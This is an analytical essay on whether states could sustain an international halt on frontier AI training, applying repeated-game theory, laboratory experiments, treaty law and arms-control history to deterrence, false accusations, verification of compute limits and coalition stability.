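The AI company Anthropic's own threshold shows how hard it can be to agree that somebody has reached one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company meets the threshold when AI is plausibly making capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic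 using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval includes the threshold of 2. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that full disclosure risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A government would have the same reason to withhold evidence from a rival, and Anthropic had at least invited its examiners.

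The problem gets worse when each state judges the danger for itself. Suppose State A's experts are sure that the danger begins 10 steps ahead, while State B's are sure that it begins 40 steps ahead. B has no reason to stop at 10 steps, so A does not stop there either. The halt can hold only if the two governments' estimates are close, however confident each government is in its own. A vague trigger also makes false accusations of cheating more likely.

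### From students to governments

The students played anonymously for small sums, and their instructions never mentioned climate change. They were also equals, and none of them profited from another's loss, whereas a government might profit from a rival's. However, in Barrett's model, coordination under uncertainty is easier when there are few countries, which favours an AI halt.

A spinning wheel set the uncertain thresholds, so every student knew the odds, but nobody can give governments such odds for AI. There may not even be a threshold. If the risk rises gradually with capability, no single step would be dangerous enough by itself to deter a state.

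The size of the loss might outweigh all this. In the example, if crossing the line causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the tolerable range widens from 20 steps to 200, so a government that expected extinction might stop with only a rough idea of where the line was. Barrett makes a similar point about the economist Martin Weitzman's work on extreme climate risks. If the possible loss is so bad that any reduction in the risk justifies any sacrifice, each country should act alone and needs no treaty. But many governments may not fear the loss that much.

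Climate diplomacy offers some support for this finding outside the laboratory. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 named a limit of two degrees of warming, and countries then made pledges that virtually guaranteed they would miss it. Barrett and Dannenberg see this as the same pattern they found in games with an uncertain threshold. But the accord also had no means of enforcement, which could explain the result even without uncertainty about the threshold. The students in their experiments also played for money only once and had no later round in which to punish a member who withheld contributions.

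## Testing whether the threat of a resumed race deters cheating

Governments, unlike the students in those experiments, would still have to deal with each other after one of them cheated, so the threat of a resumed race could hold them to a halt. The usual way to test that threat is with the grim trigger, the strategy of halting until the other side cheats and then racing for ever. Nothing in the payoff table punishes a cheat more harshly, so if the grim trigger does not deter a state, a milder threat will not either. (Whether the other side would really carry it out is a separate test.)

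### The critical discount factor

If both states keep the halt, each gets C in every period. Next period's C counts as δC today, the one after as δ²C, and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and R in every later period, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, or

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

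In the running example, this critical value is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a state has to give the next period at least half the weight of the current one. The payoffs in Gan's model would give a critical value of only 0.32 if his game were simply repeated.

S, the payoff from halting alone, is not in the formula because a state deciding whether to cheat on a compliant partner does not risk halting alone. S matters a good deal if the state doubts that its partner will comply.

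### When detection is slow

In this calculation the other side responds one period after the cheating starts. If it needs L periods to find out and respond, the cheat collects T in all of them, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With monthly periods and a 12-month lag, δ¹² must be at least 0.5, so the monthly δ must be at least 0.944.

| Lag | Monthly δ needed | The same weight over a year |
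|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.500 | 0.0002 |
| 6 months | 0.891 | 0.25 |
| 12 months | 0.944 | 0.50 |
| 24 months | 0.972 | 0.71 |

On these figures, ordinary impatience does little to weaken deterrence. A government that gives next year 90 per cent of this year's weight would still comply with a lag of six years. The bigger problem is that a secret programme changes the payoffs while it runs. A state that has trained in secret for a year enters the open race with a year's head start, so the race punishes it less than its rival. If it expects a payoff of 2 from that race instead of 1, the critical value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it expects 3, the race is no worse than the halt, and the threat of a race will not deter it however patient it is.

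Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this head start in their model of two AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. The firms are "pacing" when they advance only as fast as safety does, which restrains them less than a halt would.

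The grim trigger sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race, provided they see each other's progress immediately and the risk is low enough that racing remains a credible punishment. This agrees with the formula above, where δ^L approaches 1 as L approaches zero, so any C greater than R is enough.

If each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, the result depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay. At high risk, it survives any delay, because a cheat would be too likely to destroy its own profits. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant risk, and growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6 and 0.61 units at a risk of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but increasing the risk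 by half makes the maximum delay about seven times as long.

Fast monitoring also helps a state that would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has given up. The shorter the delay, the smaller the extra lead a firm can gain by holding out, so with fast monitoring neither firm has much reason to keep racing.

### What the folk theorem promises

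The general result behind these conditions is the folk theorem. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than it could secure by itself. In the running example, a state can always secure 1 by racing, so a permanent halt, worth 3 to each, qualifies. So does a lopsided deal in which A races in every fourth period while B always halts, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B 2.25.

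Racing for ever also remains an equilibrium, however patient the states are, because a state that stops alone still lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with delayed observation, joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay, even where the risk is high enough to sustain pacing. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", as quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016). If δ is above the critical value, a halt could last if both states expected it to, but they may still expect each other to race.

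The survey includes a measure of how confident a state must be in its rival before it should halt. Suppose the state thinks its rival will either follow the grim trigger or race from the start. In the running example, with δ = 0.5, the state should halt only if it is certain that the rival will follow the grim trigger. It needs to be 50 per cent sure with δ = 0.6, 20 per cent sure with δ = 0.75, and about 6 per cent sure with δ = 0.9.

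If S, the payoff from halting alone for one period, is −4 instead of 0, the state needs to be 56 per cent sure at δ = 0.75 and 24 per cent sure at δ = 0.9. An assessor should therefore look for a δ well above the critical value, especially when a state strongly fears halting alone.

### An end that the cheat can choose

So far there has always been a next period, but some opponents of a pause deny that there would be one with AI. They argue that above some level of capability, the leading state's AI speeds up its own improvement faster than anyone else can catch up, so a state that passes that level has won. During the Cold War, owning a nuclear weapon did not win the contest, and the other side would have known within minutes if somebody had used one. With AI, a state might cross the decisive level without anyone noticing until it was too late.

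If this is right, a state that cheats successfully gets T or better in every later period and never drops to R. Patience then makes the halt harder to sustain, because a patient state puts more weight on a permanent gain.

The threat of a resumed race can deter cheating even if the halt is certain to collapse eventually. The halt might collapse for reasons that neither state controls, such as a war or a discovery in a third country. A random end of this kind has the same effect as extra impatience. If each government gives next year a weight of 0.95 and sees a 30 per cent chance of such a collapse each year, it behaves as though δ were 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is still above 0.5, so both states can have good reason to keep the halt until it collapses.

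A known last round does more damage to the halt. Both states race in that round because no punishment can follow. Since they will race then anyway, the threat of a resumed race can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out a halt in every earlier round.

An end that the cheat can bring about is different again. Let q be the chance that a breakout becomes decisive before the others respond. If a decisive winner simply keeps T for ever, complying is worthwhile when

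δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With δ = 0.9 in the running example, the halt can hold for q up to 0.44. If decisive victory is worth 10 in every later period instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.20. The objection is therefore serious even if victory is far from certain, because a one-in-five chance of a large enough prize can be worth the risk of a resumed race. But it shows that a halt is impossible only if q is high.

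### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues repeat RAND's game until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect an interim return on their progress and play again. If AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-round game. The interim return is u to each country if both keep to the baseline pace, v to each if both accelerate, and w to a country that accelerates alone. Under the grim trigger, once either country accelerates, both accelerate in every later round.

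A country that keeps to the baseline expects (A + B)/2 from AGI, plus u for each of the p/(1 − p) rounds that pass on average before it arrives. A country that accelerates first improves its chance of winning this round, and gets w instead of u if nobody wins. In exchange, it bears the shared cost c and gets only v in later rounds. Restraint holds when

c + (u − v)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(w − v).

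With the earlier values A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If we add illustrative interim returns of u = 1, v = 0.5 and w = 1.5, the condition becomes 0.5p > (1 − p)², which is true only when p is above 0.5.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Value of restraint | Value of accelerating first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
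| 0.9 | 15.00 | 10.60 |

If AGI is likely to arrive this round, there is little future left to protect, so p, much like δ in the ordinary game, determines how much future rounds matter.

The length of a round matters as much as p. If a round lasts a year, p = 0.5 means a 50% chance of AGI within the year, and both sides of the original condition equal 1.5, so restraint is on the point of failing. If the countries can detect and respond to acceleration within a month, a round lasts only a month. With the same yearly chance of AGI and a twelfth of the interim returns in each round, the left side is 1.70 and the right side is 0.19, so restraint is secure even though AGI is no further away.

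The model is a poor guide to a halt in other respects. AGI can arrive even if nobody accelerates, and its probability, p, is the same whatever the countries do. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed p as a limitation, mainly because accumulated research might make AGI more likely over time, but a halt changes p more directly. AGI should be very unlikely while everyone complies and more likely when somebody cheats, and the cheat will probably be the one to get it.

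The example can include both effects if AGI cannot arrive during a halt but has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round in which any state races. A state that races alone is certain to get it first. With δ = 0.9 and RAND's other payoffs unchanged, cheating is worth 6.6, while the halt is worth ten times a state's return from each round of halting. At a return of 1 per round, the halt is worth 10, so it holds. If halting deprives the states of so many benefits that the return drops below 0.66, they cheat.

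### What a cheat still has to fear

One reply to the end-of-game objection is that a state that wins by cheating might not survive, because it could lose control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of losing control. If that loss is four times as bad as winning is good, and a decisive victory is worth 10 per period, a successful breakout has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 per period. The halt is worth 3, so the state complies even if it is sure that the breakout would be decisive. With a 5 per cent risk, the expected payoff rises to 7.5, and a q above 0.27 is enough to tempt the state to cheat.

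The danger that a secret project poses to the state running it could deter cheating without inspectors, but the governments most tempted to cheat are likely to be the ones that believe least in that danger. This deterrent could also weaken as the halt succeeds. If researchers use the time to make AI easier to control, a secret project becomes less dangerous to the state that runs it, and the other members have to rely more on retaliation.

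It is also unclear how often a lead would be decisive. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause while the leader waits. The follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches the model's target level of AI first, in month 39.6, after the pause has ended. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, such as for coercion. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on coordination failures, gives independent discovery by rivals, besides espionage, as a reason even a decisive lead may be temporary. An irreversible lead is still possible, but both points are reasons to estimate q instead of setting it to 1.

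The most practical reply is to halt far below the decisive level. If a secret project needs 24 months to get from the capability trigger to the decisive level, and the others find it after 12, they still have 12 months to respond. If the trigger is only six months below the decisive level, the same inspectors find the project six months too late. The time between the two levels therefore has to be longer than it takes to detect a breakout and respond to it, and faster progress shortens the response window. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also argues against waiting until AI reaches human level. But halting earlier gives up more of AI's benefits, which lowers C.

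This seems to be the best answer to the objection, because it does not depend on what a rival government believes about losing control. Its weak point is that nobody knows where the decisive level is, so the parties would have to leave a large margin.

### How people play repeated dilemmas

Laboratory experiments test whether the prospect of further rounds affects how often people cooperate. Experimenters usually end the game at random, so the chance of another round serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Where mutual cooperation could in theory be an equilibrium, 51 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their first game, compared with 34 per cent where it could not. By their seventh game, the figures were 49 and 14 per cent.

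The next table gives their estimates of first-round cooperation at three probabilities of another round. The estimates come from a statistical model fitted to the combined data, for payoffs with a critical value of about 0.33.

| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

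People cooperate more when another round is more likely, but most of this effect comes with practice. Between the lowest and highest chance of another round, cooperation rises by 13 percentage points among beginners and by 61 points among people playing their fifteenth game. Governments entering a first AI halt would be closer to the beginners, though they have advisers and a long record of other treaties to learn from. That record may matter, since people in these experiments were 12 points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

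A high chance of another round did not guarantee cooperation. Three sets of games had an 87.5 per cent chance, and theory allowed cooperation in all three, but the cooperation rates in the seventh game were 86, 35 and 30 per cent. The two low rates came from games with a larger temptation to cheat or a heavier loss from cooperating alone. This is more evidence that S matters, although the critical value does not depend on it.

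A random end also seems to protect cooperation better than a known one. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with a random end to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length, and found more cooperation in the random-end games. The survey also cites an experiment on contributions to a public good that found no difference on average, although contributions fell more sharply towards a known end. None of these games let a player win outright and stop the others from replying, so they do not test the end-of-game objection.

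Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a situation closer to the AI case in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They put 338 people into two-player races of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Both findings come from exploratory analysis. If governments behave similarly, one suspected violation could set off others, and a government that had fallen behind would be harder to keep in the agreement.

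The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected, for example, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, but the two groups played unsafely about equally often. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and it was nothing like a loss of control over AI. Still, the result is a reason not to rely heavily on a cheater's fear of its own technology.

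## Testing whether states would carry out the threat, and on what evidence

The grim trigger deters cheating only if the cheat expects the other state to carry it out. In the running example, racing forever gives the injured state 1 per period, while resuming the halt would give it 3. If the cheat offers to stop, both states gain by resuming the halt. A state that foresees this can take 5 once and then return to 3 per period, so the threat does not deter it.

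### Threats that both sides would rather drop

The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin developed a theory of this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They accept that neither player would abandon the punishment alone, but the two can agree to abandon it together. Governments that negotiated a halt can also negotiate an end to the punishment for breaking it.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a situation in which both players would do better by switching to what it prescribes in another situation. The grim trigger fails this test because after a violation it prescribes a race worth 1 to each state, and both would do better by switching back to the halt it prescribes when the record is clean, which is worth 3 to each. A plan to race in every situation passes because it contains nothing better to switch to, so passing the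 test does not make an agreement a good one. A stricter version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would be better for both players. Economists have proposed several rival definitions, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the matter "a longstanding challenge".

The objection applies only to the grim trigger's promise to keep racing after the cheat offers to stop. While the cheat is still racing, the injured state gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting, so it will race. Gan likewise says his pause will hold only if states can credibly restart.

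### Making the cheat do penance

A punishment survives renegotiation if the injured side would rather carry it out than drop it. Eric van Damme found one for the prisoner's dilemma in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). After a violation, the state that cheated halts alone for one period while the other races, and then both halt again. If the cheating state refuses to halt alone, the punishment starts over.

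In the running example, the injured state gets 5 during the penance. It would get only 3 by forgiving, so it has no wish to renegotiate. A state that cheats gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next period (0 instead of 3). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if 3δ ≥ 2, which means that δ must be at least 2/3. In general,

δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S).

The state that cheated must also be willing to serve the penance. Racing for another period would earn it 1 instead of 0, but would delay its return to the halt and lose it 3 in the next period. It serves the penance if δ is at least 1/3.

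The grim trigger needed a δ of only 1/2, so a believable threat requires states to be more patient. Lengthening the penance to two periods lowers the required δ to about 0.58, but a third period raises it to 0.69, because an impatient cheat would rather keep racing than serve all three.

Farrell and Maskin show that in a prisoner's dilemma like this one, sufficiently patient players can still sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) finds a mistake in the proof of the general theorem and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions. The calculation above does not depend on that proof.

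### Whether a state caught ahead would accept

The head start from a secret programme makes refusing penance more attractive to the state that ran it. If continuing to race would bring that state 2 per period instead of 1, it accepts a one-period penance only if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. At 2.5 per period, δ must be at least 0.83, and at 3 or more the state refuses however patient it is.

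The penance also requires the cheat to halt while its rival trains past the capability trigger and perhaps overtakes it. A government that cheated because it was afraid of falling behind would find this very hard to accept. Making the penance harsher deters cheating more strongly but makes it less believable that a cheat would serve it. If halting alone is worth −4 instead of 0, a δ of 2/7 is enough for the prospect of penance to deter a state, so even quite impatient states are deterred. But a state that has already cheated will serve the penance only if its δ is at least 5/7.

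The injured state may also be unwilling to carry out the penance, which requires it to train past the trigger. The halt exists because such training is dangerous. If the injured state's government values racing alone at only 2, because of the risk of losing control, it would rather forgive the violation and get 3. This does no harm when both governments see the danger that way, because then neither wants to cheat. It is a problem when a government that sees little danger cheats on one that sees a great deal, since the more frightened government has more to lose from the violation but its threat to retaliate is less believable.

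The parties could agree on another kind of penance, such as having the cheat close data centres or give up chips while everyone else stays halted. This hurts the cheat without pushing anyone else past the trigger, although the cheat keeps whatever its researchers have learned. Penance seems realistic mainly for violations that the other side catches early, because a state with a large lead has too much to give up.

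### Why more parties weaken the threat

With more than two states, those that punish also lose the benefits of each other's restraint. Barrett's pessimistic 1994 result on environmental treaties came from two models, one of which was a repeated game with renegotiation-proof punishments. He worked out the limit in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), a working version of *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999).

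His model has N identical countries. In the terms of a halt, when z of them halt, each country that races gets bz, and each country that halts gets dz − c, where c is the cost of halting. After a violation, the cheat halts alone until it has made amends, and all the others race. Only one country is halting during this penance, so each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgave the cheat and everyone halted, each would get dN − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means that

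N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The next table uses one of Barrett's examples, with b = d = 3 and c = 4.

| Countries | Each gets if all halt | Each punisher gets during the penance | Would they punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 11 | 3 | No |

The threat is no longer credible with three countries. In another of Barrett's examples, where b and d are 1 and c is 149, it remains credible with up to 150 countries, but full cooperation among all 150 is worth only 1 to each. The more a group gains by cooperating, the more it loses by suspending cooperation to punish a member, so large agreements are easiest to sustain when their members gain little from them.

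Barrett argues that no credible punishment does better than this one, but his three-country case suggests a way around the limit if only one of the injured countries races. That country gets 6 by racing and would get 5 by forgiving, so it will not agree to call off the punishment. The cheat gets 2 instead of 5, which is enough to deter a patient state. This could fail because the other injured country also drops from 5 to 2 and would be willing to pay the racing country to forgive.

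Barrett's limit on the number of countries does not constrain an AI halt between the United States and China. It would first be tested if there were a third frontier power. His model assumes that countries gain nothing from overtaking each other. Rival states might gain from it, and that would make them more willing to punish violations than the model implies.

### What each response costs the state that uses it

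Resuming the race is only one way to respond to a violation. The next table compares what the injured state gets in the next period if it carries out its response with what it gets if it drops the response, assuming the cheat has offered to stop. The 0.5 that a state loses by using sanctions or a cyberattack is illustrative, like the rest of the running example.

| Response | Goes ahead | Drops it |
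|---|---|---|
| Both states race | 1 | 3 |
| The injured state races while the cheat does penance | 5 | 3 |
| Sanctions | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | 2.5 | 3 |

Of these punishments, only the penance benefits the state that uses it. A state that imposes sanctions loses trade for as long as they last, and if it bans chip exports, it loses sales and gives the target a reason to make its own chips. Sanctions still harm the sender less than a race would, and they leave the halt in place, so a government might well keep them up for a while to protect its reputation. They therefore suit minor violations but are unlikely to outweigh the gain from a large one.

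Treaty law offers a more gradual way to resume training. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has more than two parties, a single state can suspend its own obligations when the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret training past the trigger probably would. Suspension in itself does almost no harm to the state that uses it, and it lets a government resume some training without abandoning the agreement or looking like the one that broke it. But the convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, which is a long time to wait if the cheating state is still training.

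Governments do not always use these rights quickly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, but did not suspend its own obligations until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is habitually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because officials want to protect the negotiating process. The INF case fits that description, although the United States did eventually act.

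*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that a state's bid for AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage is attractive because the state carrying it out does not have to race. A covert cyberattack might bring the attacker little harm, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival could lead to the attacker's own destruction, so the threat becomes less believable as it becomes more destructive.

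An attack that only returns the cheat to the halt stops the secret project but doesn't punish the cheat, which keeps its payoff of 5 from cheating. With δ = 0.9, an attack deters cheating only if it destroys something worth at least 2.2 to the cheat. The attacker also has to know where the project is, while a government can resume its own training on a general suspicion. Limited resumption therefore seems the most believable response to a serious violation, as long as the government using it isn't too afraid of what it would be training.

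### Punishing states that did not cheat

The discussion so far has assumed that every alarm is true. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) studies what happens when some are false. It models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing too much, or just that demand has fallen. The firms agree to a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a set level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

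If each of two states independently has a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly accusing the other, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. Under the grim trigger, a halt that nobody violates would then last about 25 months on average, with a 62 per cent chance of surviving the first year and a 9 per cent chance of surviving five years.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting, since an honest state expects to lose the halt before long anyway. Let f be the monthly chance that the halt breaks when both states comply, and m the chance that it breaks when one of them cheats. With the running example's payoffs in each month, the grim trigger deters if

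δ ≥ 1/(1 + m − 2f).

If m is less than twice f, no amount of patience is enough. The table gives three example cases and converts the monthly requirement into the weight a state must give to next year.

| False accusations by each state, per month | Chance that the halt breaks in a month of cheating | Average life of an honest halt | Weight on next year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No limit | 0.32 |
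| 2% | 10% | 25 months | 0.78 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 250 months | 0.61 |

In the last row, the states demand stronger evidence before they act. They miss more violations, but the halt is easier to sustain than in the row above and lasts ten times as long. A treaty can therefore be weaker if states resume the race at the first suspicion than if they tolerate some doubt.

Green and Porter's fixed-length punishment is another way to limit the damage. If each alarm in the 2 per cent case led to a six-month race followed by a fresh halt, the states would be halted about 81 per cent of the time. However, the shorter race deters less. Farrell and Maskin's objection also applies especially strongly, because the parties would be punishing a state they had good reason to think innocent and so would be even keener to call off the race.

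### When each government judges alone

All the members of Green and Porter's cartel see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun and why. Two governments watching each other through spies and satellites would see different evidence. If State A resumes training because of a false report that State B has cheated, B knows only that it has complied itself and that A is training again, so it sees A as the cheat. Both may then refuse to do penance because each expects it of the other.

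Private evidence creates a problem even when no one is mistaken about who started the race. A government that believes the treaty works should doubt its own report of a violation, because a rival that the treaty deters has no reason to cheat. Dismissing the report could let a real violation go unpunished, but acting on it may start a race over a violation that never happened. The government could show its evidence to the other members, but this might reveal the informant or intercepted channel it would need next time.

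Self-judged findings also give a pretext to a government that simply wants to leave. It can announce a violation, refuse to publish the evidence on security grounds, and resume training while claiming to be the injured party. An international agency could reduce this problem by collecting evidence that everyone accepts. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed how such an agency would handle disputes over non-compliance as a question for future research.

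Before the 2003 Iraq War, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still running programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The agencies based their 2002 conclusion almost entirely on presumption, and the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had hidden so much before. When an observer reasons this way, an honest state can clear itself only by opening everything to inspection.

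### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman explain that Iraq would not open everything to inspectors because visits that could prove its compliance would also have shown its enemies how to reach Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting him personally. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

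Coe and Vaynman turn this into a general theory. An agreement has to make cheating visible enough to deter it (the transparency requirement) without letting the inspecting side learn so much that it would rather attack or resume the arms race (the security requirement). If inspections that reveal violations also reveal many secrets, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the states make no deal.

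The transparency requirement can be modest. In the running example with δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, an 11 per cent chance of detection in each period is enough to deter cheating under the grim trigger. The security requirement fails if the inspecting state learns enough, for example by copying a rival's algorithms, to expect a payoff of more than 3 per period from breaking the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's own model assumes that observers may miss violations, but it leaves out the false alarms that mattered so much in Iraq.

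The other cases follow the same pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on military aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

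The INF Treaty shows that better inspection methods can rescue a deal. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round, the two sides agreed on narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

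A large data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, but it resembles an aircraft factory in that the same chips can run a permitted service or do forbidden training. The chips may also hold company secrets and military work. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that states could agree fairly easily to limit the number of large data centres. Rules about what happens inside them would need something like the INF sensor.

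### Whether anyone could tell cheating from compliance

Some opponents of a pause argue that no such sensor is possible. They say a covert project can look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety research until it crosses the decisive level, whereas a secret nuclear programme leaks evidence as it goes on. Records of computing use and published research would be almost the same whether or not a state was cheating, so collecting more of them would barely change an observer's confidence. These opponents conclude that a state should race, since it can never rule out that its rival is cheating and would most regret having paused while the rival won.

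The last step of this argument assumes that a rival's victory is the worst possible outcome. A government that thinks racing could destroy it has just as much reason to regret racing as to regret letting a rival win. The argument also requires more certainty than deterrence needs, as the 11 per cent figure shows.

Its claim about evidence is stronger, but it depends on what the halt forbids. Nobody can inspect a researcher's intentions, but if the halt bans any training run above a certain amount of computation, an inspector only needs to establish that such a run took place. Defenders of the argument reply that the danger comes from capability, and that a better algorithm might reach the decisive level of capability with a permitted amount of computation. This is a fair objection to limits on computation, and a reason to set them low.

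*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, is the most thorough test of whether states could verify such limits. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A separate data centre, checked by both sides, would then analyse sensitive records without disclosing them.

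Harack and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics about the present situation. They find that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations from outside, so spying alone is of limited use. But they disagree with the sceptics about whether cooperation can change this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. This is a forecast about tools that states would have to build and trust, and the tools could not help with a halt that begins before they exist.

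Finding an undeclared site is more feasible. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Monitoring power supplies could narrow the search, though a state might generate the electricity secretly, since some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computation would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, making the site much harder to identify.

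Spreading the work over small sites would hide it even better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that this weakens inspections for hidden clusters, but says whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still reveal them. Neither method depends on recognising a dangerous program from its code, so the sceptics' argument has much less force against them.

Even with the tamper-resistant chips that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes, intelligence agencies would still search for violations, and states would still need a believable threat of retaliation to deter them. A halt agreed now would have to rely on satellites, power data, informants and chip records. These give a state a reasonable chance of finding a large secret data centre, but little chance of proving what a declared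 one is computing.

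## Working out which states would join and stay

Power data and chip records can help catch a member that cheats, but the agreement doesn't bind a state that never joined. A halt between the United States and China could pass every test so far and still fail because a third country carried on training. An assessor therefore has to work out which states would join, and whether they would still want to halt once they knew which states had not.

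### What makes a coalition stable

The usual test comes from the theory of cartels. The economist Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues set it out in 1983 in a paper on collusive pricing. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) were among the first to apply it to environmental treaties, as was Barrett a year later. A stable coalition meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no member would do better by leaving.
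- External stability: no outsider would do better by joining.

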